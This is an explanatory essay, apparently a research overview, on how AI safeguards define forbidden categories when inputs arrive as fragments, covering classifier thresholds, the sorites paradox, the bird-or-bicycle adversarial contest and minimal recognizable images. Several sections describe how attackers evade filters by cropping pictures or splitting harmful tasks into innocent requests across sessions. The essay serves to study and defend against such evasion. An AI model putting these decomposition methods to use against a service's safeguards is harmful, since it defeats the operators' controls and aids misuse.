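# Fragmentary inputs and the definition of a restricted category

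## What a forbidden category is, and what pieces do to it

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the word in roughly this way. Many safeguards work by blocking some inputs or outputs. For example, a chatbot company that does not want its model to write instructions for a weapon puts one filter on the model's inputs and another on its outputs. Outside chatbots, photo services similarly compare uploads with known illegal images, and firms that make DNA to order screen the sequences customers send in. A safeguard's restricted category is the set of inputs or requests it exists to block.

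Somebody has to decide what belongs to a forbidden category. Complete items, such as a full illegal picture, the full sequence of a dangerous virus or a request for an entire weapon, are easy to classify. Fragments, which are made by cropping, shortening or splitting a complete item, are much harder. If an operator forbids only complete items, an attacker can send fragments. But honest users often send things that look like fragments with no complete item in mind.

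### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most modern filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, in this case "block" and "allow". A classifier usually computes a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely an input is to belong to the restricted category. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks whatever scores at or above it. The line between blocked and allowed inputs is called the decision boundary.

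Such a filter's false positive rate is the share of permitted inputs that it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of forbidden inputs that it lets through. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this trade-off on a small scale. Jev is a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer sets. They placed it as a filter in front of a small open language model and tested the pair on 970 prompts, 720 labeled "harmful" and 250 labeled "safe". The safe prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent questions that sound dangerous. Without the filter, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the safe ones. With the filter at a threshold of 0.50, the pair answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts and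 refused 10.8% of the safe ones.

Those figures describe the filter and the model together. The filter alone missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, and the model then refused five of those. "Answered" is also a loose measure of harm, because one researcher read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and found six harmless. Since XSTest consists of confusing questions, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic is presumably much lower than 10.8%.

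Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a less strict arrangement. Prompts that scored below 0.30 went straight through, and those that scored 0.90 or above were blocked. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev scored that instead. The share of safe prompts refused fell to 4.0%, but the share of harmful prompts answered rose to 5.6%. A related method is abstention, in which a classifier gives no answer on an unclear input and leaves the decision to another check or to a person.

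Changing the threshold cannot fix some errors. The question "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" scored 0.88, while a question about shooting a local politician scored 0.47. Because the harmless question scored higher, any threshold that blocks the question about the politician also blocks the one about judo.

An operator who fears misses more than false alarms can still set the threshold low. This creates a safety margin, a band of probably harmless inputs that the filter blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin tends to fall on dual-use material, which serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot about the main weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. A student, a defence official and an attacker could all type the same sentence, so a score for the sentence cannot distinguish them.

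### What the safeguard looks at

The unit of judgement is all the input a safeguard uses to make one decision. It may be one image, one question and its answer, one conversation, everything from one account, or more. A stateless filter uses only the current request, while a stateful monitor keeps earlier inputs and judges new ones together with them.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most language-model services use stateless defences, which judge each request on its own. The security guidance in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters also consider the conversation so far, because harmful intent may be spread over several turns. But the operator then has to work out which requests belong together, and can get this wrong. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor can miss an attack if it splits one attacker's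 requests across two histories. If it combines unrelated honest requests into one history, it can mistake them for an attack and block the users who sent them.

### Cropping, shortening, splitting

Cropping a picture removes part of its area and leaves the rest unchanged. What remains depends heavily on where the cut falls, so a small crop may include the one face that matters while a much larger crop may show only wall.

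Anything with an order, such as a text or a DNA sequence, can be shortened. The fragment is a run of consecutive letters, so an operator can measure its length exactly and compare it letter by letter with a stored original. This makes shortened wholes the easiest fragments to write rules about. But short runs recur, and a few words from a forbidden manual also appear in thousands of innocent texts.

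A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests, none of which is harmful alone. The attacker chooses how to divide the task, and unlike the pieces of a split document, the requests may not be verbatim parts of any original. The attacker need not lose anything by splitting the task, because they can collect every answer and combine them where the service cannot see. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reported that Talos, Cisco's security research group, found task splitting in the prompt logs of real attackers. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how common it is. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) makes no estimate, since one would require private production logs.

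### The dilemma

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put the problem of fragments in general form. Let *P* be the set of permitted strings of text. A filter takes a string *x* and returns it unchanged if *x* is in *P*. Otherwise it returns some permitted replacement, such as a refusal. Now take a forbidden string *w*. Like any complex expression, it consists of parts *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that says how the parts fit together:

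*w* = *S*({*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ})

Suppose the operator forbids *w* and nothing smaller. A user who knows *S* can then request the parts in separate conversations, receive each one because it is in *P*, and assemble *w*, even though the filter handled every string correctly.

Suppose instead that the operator forbids the parts too. The same reasoning then applies to the parts of those parts, down to single letters. Glukhov and colleagues observe that letters must stay permitted for the model to be useful, because nearly every permitted text is made of them. Forbidding every part of a forbidden whole would therefore forbid almost everything. The same is true of pictures, since any forbidden photograph contains small patches of plain colour that also occur in permitted ones.

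In the argument's extreme form, Glukhov and colleagues show that a filter permitting only two different outputs could still leak a forbidden text one bit at a time, given a capable enough model and loose checks on what users may ask it to do. They also name the argument's main limit, which is that a user who wants to build a forbidden text out of single letters has to know which letter comes next, and so must already know the text. The smaller the parts, the more the user has to know about how to put them together. Getting single letters from a chatbot doesn't help such a user, but getting finished paragraphs might help a great deal. So there ought to be a sensible cutoff somewhere between the whole text and a single letter.

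It is hard to say where, and this is a very old problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the paradox of the heap to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. The argument works equally well in reverse. A million grains are a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, so a single grain is a heap.

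If we replace the wheat with pictures, the two absurd conclusions become the two sides of the dilemma. If the whole picture is forbidden and trimming one row of pixels never makes a forbidden picture acceptable, then the last remaining row is forbidden. If that row is acceptable and adding another never makes an acceptable picture forbidden, then the whole picture is acceptable. Both arguments rely on what philosophers call tolerance: a vague word that applies to one thing seems to apply equally to anything only slightly different.

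Philosophers disagree about how to treat vague words such as "heap". Epistemicists hold that the word has a sharp boundary which nobody can know. Supervaluationists hold that in the middle cases it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. Frege and Russell saw vagueness as a defect of ordinary language, which an ideal language would replace with precise terms. Whatever the philosophical merits of their view, a filter's designer comes closest to it, because the software has to do something with each fragment. Someone sets a cut-off, and two pictures that differ by one row of pixels can then get opposite treatment. A speed limit is arbitrary in the same way and still useful, but an attacker who finds a filter's cut-off can submit fragments that fall just below it.

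Fragments are also harder than heaps to arrange in a proper heap series, which must be ordered along a dimension that settles whether the word applies. The number of grains does this for heaps, but size does not do it for fragments, because a small crop with the face in it may matter more than a large crop of wall. A limit on size is therefore a stand-in for whatever the operator cares about.

### A recipe in five steps

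As a harmless example of the dilemma, suppose a bakery has a secret five-step recipe, which the company that runs a cooking chatbot has promised to protect. Each step is ordinary on its own, such as browning the butter or resting the dough overnight. Suppose also that each step comes up in 2% of honest sessions, independently of the others, where a session is one conversation.

The company could block every session that contains any of the five steps. An honest session contains none of them with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so this rule would block 9.6% of honest sessions. Blocking only sessions with at least two steps would spare the honest sessions with exactly one, which make up 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or about 9.2%, of the total. The rule would then block 0.38% of honest sessions. If the company blocked only sessions with all five steps, it would block an honest session with probability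 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion.

| The filter blocks a session with | Honest sessions it stops | Thief who asks for all five steps in one session | Thief who asks for one step per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one step | 9.6% | stops | stops |
| any two steps | 0.38% | stops | misses |
| all five steps | about 3 in a billion | stops | misses |

Refusing only when all five steps appear together works almost perfectly against a thief who asks for everything at once. But a thief who asks for one step in each of five sessions always gets past that rule and the two-step rule. Only the rule against any single step stops this thief, but it also turns away nearly one in ten honest cooks.

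Applying the five-step rule to the whole account instead of a single session catches the patient thief, but over time it also catches many honest cooks. If a given step has a 2% chance of coming up in an honest session, the chance that it comes up at least once in 50 sessions is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and the chance that all five steps do is about 10%. The rule almost never blocked honest users when it counted by session, but it now blocks about one regular customer in ten. That share keeps growing as long as accounts stay open and the monitor keeps their full history.

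Assuming independence makes the middle rule look better than it is. Real cooks ask about related things together, and someone who browns butter for a cake is more likely than average to ask about resting the dough. Pairs of steps therefore appear in more than 0.38% of honest sessions, while at least one step appears in somewhat fewer than 9.6%.

### When every request is innocent

The patient thief's method has a formal definition. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which tests monitors on conversations between users and AI agents, write *h* for a harmful aim and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ for the requests into which a user splits it. The split is a decomposition attack when

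⋃ᵢ *q*ᵢ ⊨ *h*, and *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

The sign ⊨ here means "achieves". Together the requests achieve *h*, and no single one of them does.

A classifier that judges each request alone can make no mistakes and still let an attacker achieve *h*. The request *q*₁ does not achieve *h*, so the correct verdict is "allow", and the same holds for every request up to *q*ₖ. The classifier allows all of them, and its false negative rate is zero. Sun and colleagues conclude that better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve the ambiguity, because blocking the request may hurt an honest user and allowing it may give an attacker a necessary piece.

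The definition requires only that no request achieves this particular *h*. A request could fall short of *h* and still be forbidden in its own right, as when one step in a planned fraud is itself a theft, and then the classifier should stop it. So the result holds in full only where no request achieves any forbidden aim.

Such cases are not hard to make. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, split so that no single subtask contains both the capability and the details that make it harmful. Human checkers reviewed the "benign" labels that three guard models, which are classifiers companies train for moderation, gave to a random sample of 150 subtasks. They found the labels mostly correct, agreeing on 94.67% to 98.67% of the sample, depending on the model.

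Sun and colleagues use a stricter test for which tasks count. The service must refuse the harmful task when someone asks for it outright. The attacker's own, weaker model must be unable to complete the task without the service, but able to split it into several requests, each of which a stateless filter ought to allow. Pramod and colleagues' definition doesn't require that the weaker model be unable to complete the task without the service. This requirement matters because if the attacker could have completed the task without the service, the service's answers formally complete the set but add no danger.

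### Four rules for a fragment

An operator who wants to forbid some fragments and permit others needs a reason to treat them differently. Four such reasons are in use, and they require different kinds of knowledge.

Under a resemblance rule, a fragment is forbidden if it is close enough to a known whole. A teacher applies this kind of rule when checking a suspicious paragraph against a collection of published essays. The teacher needs the collection, a way to measure closeness, and a cut-off. The check will miss a paragraph copied from an essay outside the collection, and it will match a stock phrase that half the essays contain even when the phrase wasn't copied.

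A recognition rule forbids a fragment if an observer can tell from it what the whole is. People can still identify an elephant in a photograph cropped to the trunk, but they may not if it is cropped to a patch of grey skin. This rule doesn't require a collection, so it can cover a picture nobody has seen before. It does require a decision about how sure the observer has to be and who the observer is, since a zookeeper may recognize the elephant from the skin alone.

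Under a recovery rule, the test is whether someone can rebuild the whole from the fragment, alone or with other fragments. One scrap of a torn-up letter reveals little, but someone who holds all the scraps can read the letter. The person applying the rule therefore has to know which fragments the other party already has, and a service often cannot find that out. The answer also depends on how good the other party is at reassembly, which changes over time, so fragments that were safe to hand out last year may not be safe now. In experiments with synthetic data and existing language models, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* found that recovery from scattered pieces can improve as models become more capable.

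Finally, a contribution rule forbids a fragment if it brings someone materially closer to the harm. The sentence "the family is away on Friday" helps a burglar considerably, even though nobody could reconstruct the whole plan from it. It would not help if the family had already announced its holiday online, because the rule depends on uplift, the help a person gets beyond what they could already obtain elsewhere. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, so researchers run uplift studies, which Bengio and colleagues describe as comparisons between people who attempt a task with an AI model and people who have, for example, only the internet. The contribution rule also explains why nobody worries about a chatbot that gives out single letters. Its weakness is that a study measures groups of volunteers, while a filter is applied to one stranger whose knowledge and intentions it cannot check.

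The rules can give different results for the same fragment. Suppose the fragment is one step of the bakery's recipe, copied word for word, such as "brown the butter and let it cool overnight." A resemblance rule forbids it because it matches the stored recipe exactly. A recognition rule allows it because no cook could name the cake from it. Under a recovery rule, the result depends on whether the person asking has the other four steps. A contribution rule allows the step if every cookbook has it, but forbids it if it is the one trick that rival bakers have never guessed.

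## The bird-or-bicycle contest: a category that excludes partial objects

A designer can also avoid the problem of fragments by ruling that they do not count. Researchers at Google Brain and Paul Christiano of OpenAI did this when they proposed a contest for image classifiers in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). They wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake about a picture of a bird or a bicycle, whatever picture an attacker sends. Although neither category is forbidden, the classifier's job is close to a filter's because it has to sort every incoming picture correctly while somebody tries to make it fail.

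### Attackers without a distance limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a model err. In most research up to 2018, the attacker started with a picture from the data and could change it only slightly, for example by shifting each pixel by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit saved researchers a lot of labeling. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the changed picture can keep the original's label, because a picture that hardly differs from a picture of a bird presumably still shows a bird.

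Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible and found none, but they did find attackers who crop. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can trim or reframe the video to get past a copyright detector, and viewers accept this as long as they can follow the fight. Similarly, a harasser trying to get a compromising picture past a social network's filter only needs to keep the victim recognizable.

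Slight changes also cover almost none of the pictures an attacker could send. Brown and colleagues took 40,152 test pictures of 229 by 229 pixels and estimated what share of all possible pictures of that size lies within 16 steps per pixel of at least one of them. Their formula gives at most 40,152 × (32/256)⁵²⁴⁴¹, or about 1 in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. (The paper prints 1 in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, which seems to be a slip, but the share is practically zero either way.)

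The contest therefore dropped the limit. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, allowed attackers to photograph birds, render them in 3D, edit pictures together or generate new ones with a model. An unrestricted adversarial example is a picture of this kind that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not it resembles any picture in a dataset. Attackers also received each classifier's code and trained parameters, so they could search for its weak points directly.

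A defender's classifier had three possible answers, "bird", "bicycle" and "abstain". A single picture broke the defence if the human judges unanimously labelled it a bicycle and the classifier answered "bird", or the reverse. Abstaining on an attacker's picture carried no penalty, so a classifier that always abstained would have been unbeatable. To prevent this, the organisers also required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived 90 days of attacks, and the other half to people who broke defences.

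### What counted as a bird

Without a distance limit, nearness no longer supplied the labels, so people had to. At least three judges would look at each submission and say whether it contained a bird, or a depiction of one, and then answer the same question about bicycles. They could answer "definitely" or give a best guess. A definite answer also meant that the judge was confident no other judge would guess the opposite. The judges then marked the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle. A picture counted as unambiguous only if it met all of these conditions:

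- Every judge answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.
- The largest object took up at least half of the image.
- The object was complete, with no part of it beyond the edge of the picture.
- Nothing stood in front of any part of the object.
- The object was a real bird or bicycle, or a photorealistic rendering of one, and not a painting, toy or sculpture.

If any judge was uncertain, the organisers discarded the picture, although a defender or, in exceptional cases, an attacker could appeal to a review board. Brown and Olsson said they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders. They gave a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an ambiguous picture, and an aerial view of a park as an example of one that was not obvious.

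These conditions made the category nearly sharp. A bird with the tip of its tail cut off was excluded, so nobody had to decide how much of a bird was enough. This avoided the paradox of the heap, since removing even one grain would disqualify the heap. Certainty is still vague, but the demand for unanimity excluded doubtful pictures instead of putting them in either class. The contest set no requirements for how the classifier labeled excluded pictures, so it could call a cropped bird a bicycle with complete confidence and still count as unbroken.

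The operator of a safeguard cannot discard a picture as the contest's organisers could. When a cropped picture arrives at an upload filter, the service has to publish it or block it. The attacker also chooses what to send, and will send whatever the designer declared invalid. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who got explicit pictures past detectors with conspicuous distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle over the image. The contest's judges would have rejected a bird behind such a rectangle as occluded, whatever the classifier answered.

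### Too sensitive and too steady

Suppose, then, that the classifier must handle crops as well. Researchers usually ask of a robust classifier that small changes to a picture leave its answer alone. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer to a picture *x*, and *O*(*x*) for the label people would give it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also let *O* return a "garbage class", ⊥, for pictures that nobody can label. The distance ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ between two pictures might be the number of pixels that differ, or the largest change in any one pixel. A classifier is robust at *x* within a distance ε if

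*f*(*x*′) = *O*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

A classifier is too sensitive when a small change flips its answer although people still see the same thing. The opposite failure, which researchers call excessive invariance, occurs when a small change alters what people see, so that *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*), but the classifier's answer stays the same.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how extreme this can be. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards, turning its internal values into a picture. Only some of those values affect the classifier's decision. They combined the decisive values from one photograph with the remaining values from a second, and computed the resulting picture. It looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for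 all 1,000 classes. A conventional network that cannot run backwards failed in much the same way.

Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained for robustness within a set distance were more vulnerable to errors of excessive invariance than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues then measured the effect on handwritten digits. They altered digits slightly until people read them as different digits, in one case turning a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Forty people labeled the results. On digits whose meaning had changed after edits to a few pixels, an undefended classifier agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, while five robust classifiers agreed only 27% to 58%.

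One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could move its answer away from the original label. The researchers made 100 altered digits within that limit by computer, and the model agreed with people on 63% of them. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed on 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, which it did even where the alteration had turned the digit into a different one.

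Distance in pixels does not follow meaning. Let ε\*(*x*) be the size of the smallest change that moves *x* into a different class. A classifier that is robust only to changes smaller than ε\*(*x*) may still misclassify pictures after larger changes that people consider harmless, while one that is robust to all larger changes as well has to ignore some that matter. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had such a distance could label a new picture by finding its nearest labeled neighbour. They also point out that ε\*(*x*) is bound to be small for photographs of small objects, because a small patch is enough to hide the object.

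Their definition of an invariance error counts only changes from one real class to another. A picture of a bird that is reduced to an unrecognizable scrap moves into the garbage class, so the definition leaves it out, much as the contest did. For a safeguard, this change matters most, because at some point a forbidden picture becomes a harmless fragment.

### A series of ever tighter crops

Take a photograph of a bird, 200 pixels wide and 200 high. Remove one row of pixels at a time from the bottom, and fill the gap with grey so that the picture keeps its size. Frame 0 is the whole photograph and frame 200 is plain grey. Neighbouring frames differ in at most 200 of 40,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the picture. Suppose that people recognize the bird up to frame 150 and no longer do from frame 151 on. (How small a piece people can really recognize is an empirical matter, and the answer varies with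 the picture.)

Now ask for a classifier that does two things. It should agree with people on every frame, and it should give the same answer to any two pictures that differ in 200 pixels or fewer. The demand for steady answers forces

*f*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₁) = … = *f*(*x*₂₀₀),

because each frame lies within 200 pixels of the next. But agreement with people requires *f*(*x*₀) to be "bird" and *f*(*x*₂₀₀) to be "no bird". No classifier can do both, and a bigger model or more training data would not help. A perfectly steady classifier that answers "bird" is wrong about the last 50 frames, and one that answers "no bird" is wrong about the first 151. This is the old paradox again, with the tolerance of vague words written into a specification.

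Even if the share of people who see a bird falls gradually from 100% to zero, the majority label still changes at the frame where that share drops below one half.

Published robustness tests avoid the contradiction because they require steady answers only around the pictures in a test set. If the test set contains only whole birds, a change of up to 200 pixels can turn frame 0 into frame 1 but no later frame, which is far from the point where the label changes. The contest's clean pictures all showed whole objects. An upload filter also receives crops from honest users, and if it has to label both frame 150 and frame 151 correctly, it cannot be robust at either. An operator could require steady answers everywhere except near the change of label. That requirement is consistent, but it leaves out the fragments that an attacker would try.

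### What abstention buys

The contradiction disappears if the classifier can also abstain. It can label frames up to 140 "bird", abstain on frames 141 to 160, and label later frames "no bird". It then never gives a wrong answer, and no change of 20 rows or fewer switches it from one definite answer to the other. But there are now two cut-offs instead of one, and whether this matters depends on what happens to the picture when the classifier abstains.

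Abstention also helps less than one might expect against an attacker who makes small changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers a classifier that may reject pictures. The classifier is robust within ε if it labels the original picture *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every picture within ε of *x*. Tramèr proves that anyone who has a classifier robust in this sense can build another that never rejects and is robust within ε/2.

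Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2, to a picture *z*. The new classifier looks for a picture within ε/2 of *z* that the old one does not reject, and copies the old one's answer. *x* itself is always one such picture. Any picture it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*, where the old classifier never gives a wrong answer, so the copied answer is right.

A similar argument works in the other direction, so allowing a classifier to abstain doubles the distance it can withstand, but no more. The search would take far too long to run in practice, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking other people's claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published defences that detect and reject altered pictures. For 12 of them, the reported results would have implied an ordinary classifier far more robust than any that existed then.

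Goldwasser and colleagues dropped the distance limit, as the contest had. Their method learns from labeled pictures drawn from an ordinary source *P*, and then receives a batch of unlabeled pictures from any other source *Q*, which may be an attacker. It needs the whole batch, because an attacker who finds one mistake can send the same picture again and again, and only the repetition gives the attack away. Under certain assumptions about the category, they prove that with high probability

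(share of *P* rejected) + (share of *Q* answered wrongly) ≤ τ,

where τ is a number that more data makes smaller. The method thus makes few mistakes on the attacker's pictures and rejects few ordinary ones.

The guarantee does not limit how many pictures from *Q* the method rejects. The only limit Goldwasser and colleagues can give is that this share is at most the share of *P* rejected plus the statistical distance between *P* and *Q*, which runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. When the distance is 1, the method may reject everything from *Q*. That is fine if *Q* comes only from an attacker, but honest users also send unfamiliar things. In one experiment, the method was trained on lower-case letters and then tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Its accuracy stayed high, and most of what it rejected was either adversarial letters or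 capitals, though there was nothing wrong with the capitals. It could also reject a user's holiday photograph because of an unusual crop.

In the contest, nothing more had to be done with a picture once a classifier abstained, but a service must still decide what to do with it. If the service publishes the pictures on which its classifier abstains, attackers will try to cause abstentions, which is easier than causing wrong answers. If it blocks them, every abstention on a permitted picture is a false positive. The contest's allowance of 20% would be far too high here, since a service with a million permitted uploads a day could block 200,000 of them. Human reviewers could look at the pictures instead, but at 30 seconds each that would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time shifts. Some operators still block a wide margin on purpose, as Anthropic did with its model Claude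 Fable 5.

### After the warm-up

The full contest seems never to have opened. The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels slightly and one that shifted and rotated the picture. The scoreboard in the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives each model's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it was allowed to choose. An ordinary network from September 2018 scored 92.2% against shifts and rotations, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. In December 2019 an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% against all three. The repository still describes the organisers as checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an entry on Good First Issue, a site that lists open-source projects.

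A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of how well a model handles arbitrary pictures. Brown and colleagues wrote a trivial defence that added random noise to the picture and rounded the model's scores to 0 or 1. This defence completely stopped both pixel attacks without making the model any better at telling birds from bicycles.

Later research on unrestricted attacks has kept the contest's exclusion. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) formally define an unrestricted adversarial example, assuming that the original picture has exactly one correct label. They acknowledge that this excludes ambiguous pictures. They also require that people not notice the alteration. They tested six attacks on 346 participants, three that changed colours and three that used image generators, and none produced pictures that passed as unmodified. This gives the operator of a filter little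 reassurance, because people watching a pirated boxing match don't care whether the picture looks altered.

More recent experiments have tested whether models notice when they can no longer see enough to answer. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered indoor scenes, hid an object step by step behind furniture, and asked eight vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, questions about the scene. As less of the object remained visible, the models abstained only slightly more often, and not consistently. More structured prompts improved their answers about fully hidden objects, but there was a trade-off with accuracy on questions they could have answered. For partly hidden objects, Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions that human reviewers could reliably answer, so even a benchmark about occlusion leaves out the cases on which people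 would disagree.

The nearest thing to the series of crops is an experiment in Fauzan and Surya (2026), *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*. They added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs at eight densities, reducing visibility from 250 metres to just under 2, and asked five small open models to identify an object inside a red box. The models' accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. In the thickest fog, four of the five did no better than chance, yet still gave their chosen answers an average probability of between 0.68 and 0.84. The models did much better when the list of answers included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", which they chose at about the point where their accuracy collapsed. Changing the wording of that option to "I don't know" moved one model's cut-off to thicker fog.

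*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) gives little reason to expect a model's own uncertainty to identify the pictures on which people disagree. In a set of small photographs with many human labels each, people gave more than one valid label to 50.4% of the pictures, while the eight image classifiers in the study converged on one. Across that set and another of facial expressions, a single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at only 0.24 to 0.55. A filter that abstained whenever such a model was unsure would abstain on many pictures that people find clear and answer confidently on many that they dispute.

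Training can shift this somewhat. *HumblePRM* (2026) describes a reward model, a program that scores another model's work during training. It scores each reasoning step, and judges what the model perceived separately from how confident it sounded. A small vision-language model trained this way abstained more often on ambiguous pictures, and its accuracy on clear ones stayed close to that of a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. The method relies on a collection of ambiguous pictures, so somebody first had to decide which pictures belonged in it.

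## Cropped and cut-up pictures: how small a piece can be recognised

The bird-or-bicycle contest excluded all pictures of incomplete objects, so running it did not require knowing how much of a bird people need to see to recognise one. Vision researchers have measured this directly. Their results matter to any safeguard with a recognition rule, which depends on what an observer can identify.

### Trimming a picture until people fail

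Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still name. They showed people a picture of an object and asked what it was. If at least half answered correctly, the researchers made five slightly reduced versions, called descendants. Four were cropped, each at a different corner, and the fifth kept the full view at a lower resolution, for example 48 by 48 pixels instead of 50 by 50. The researchers then showed each descendant to new participants and made five more from every one that at least half could name.

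A branch of this search ended at a piece that people could name when they could not name any of its five descendants. Ullman and colleagues call such a piece a minimal recognizable configuration, or minimal image. It can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels. People can recognise an object from many different parts, so a class of object can have many minimal images. Ullman's lecture slides, *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, give an average of 16.9 per class.

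The search took more than 15,000 participants because each person could judge only one piece of any picture. Ullman explains in a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare that a person who has recognized a larger piece will recognize a smaller one from memory.

The researchers then measured how far recognition falls when a minimal image is reduced by one more step. The recognition gap is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the share of people who name the minimal image and *q* is the share who name its least recognisable descendant. In one pair on Ullman's slides, recognition fell from 93% to 3%, and in another from 88% to 14%. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), who re-examined the study in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, give the average gap for people as 0.71.

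Part of that gap comes from the definition. At least half of the participants name a minimal image and fewer than half name each descendant, so recognition always falls somewhat. Comparing the minimal image with the worst of its five descendants makes the fall larger. But a fall from 51% to 49% would have met the definition, and the real falls were much steeper.

Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, studied what gets lost in that last step. Besides naming a minimal image, people consistently pointed out an average of eight parts inside it, such as a horse's eye or the knot of a tie. The difference between a minimal image and its unrecognisable descendant could be one missing piece of outline, or two outlines that no longer met. The researchers also edited minimal images directly. In one, they recoloured at most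 four pixels so that the horse's eye was no longer darker than its surroundings. Recognition dropped significantly for many of the features they tested in this way.

A minimal image has no parts to spare, unlike an ordinary photograph, which can lose a part and remain recognizable. As a result, along a given series of crops there is often one step at which most people stop recognizing the object, rather than a gradual decline. The size at which this happens varies with the picture and the way it is trimmed, so no fixed size limit would match that step in every case.

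The 50% threshold is also a convention, and it suits an experiment better than a safeguard. The study counts a crop that 14% of people can name as unrecognizable, but if a service shows that crop to 1,000 users, about 140 of them will know what it is.

### The dispute over machines

Ullman and colleagues also tested the machine vision algorithms of the time on the minimal images and their descendants. The algorithms recognized minimal images less well than people did, and their accuracy fell gradually instead of suddenly. The average gap in recognition between minimal images and their descendants was only 0.14, though it varied widely. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes critical for recognition that the models lacked.

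In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) checked whether neural networks have their own sudden drops in recognition elsewhere. Because computers classify crops far faster than people, they could test three well-known networks on every square crop of a given size in 500 photographs. They looked for "fragile recognition images", crops where moving the window by one pixel or shrinking it by two pixels switches the network's answer between right and wrong.

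Fragile crops were common. When the side of the crop was 20% of the picture's shorter side, almost 8% of crops were fragile for a network called ResNet. At 80%, almost 2% were. People could hardly tell the two versions of a fragile crop apart and recognized them at similar rates. The definition closest to a minimal image requires every two-pixel shrink to change the network's answer. At the 20% size, about 0.4% of crops met it. Training on crops reduced the number of fragile ones but left many.

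Verdicts switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. Trimming two pixels from a photograph could therefore cause a false alarm for an honest user or let a forbidden picture through.

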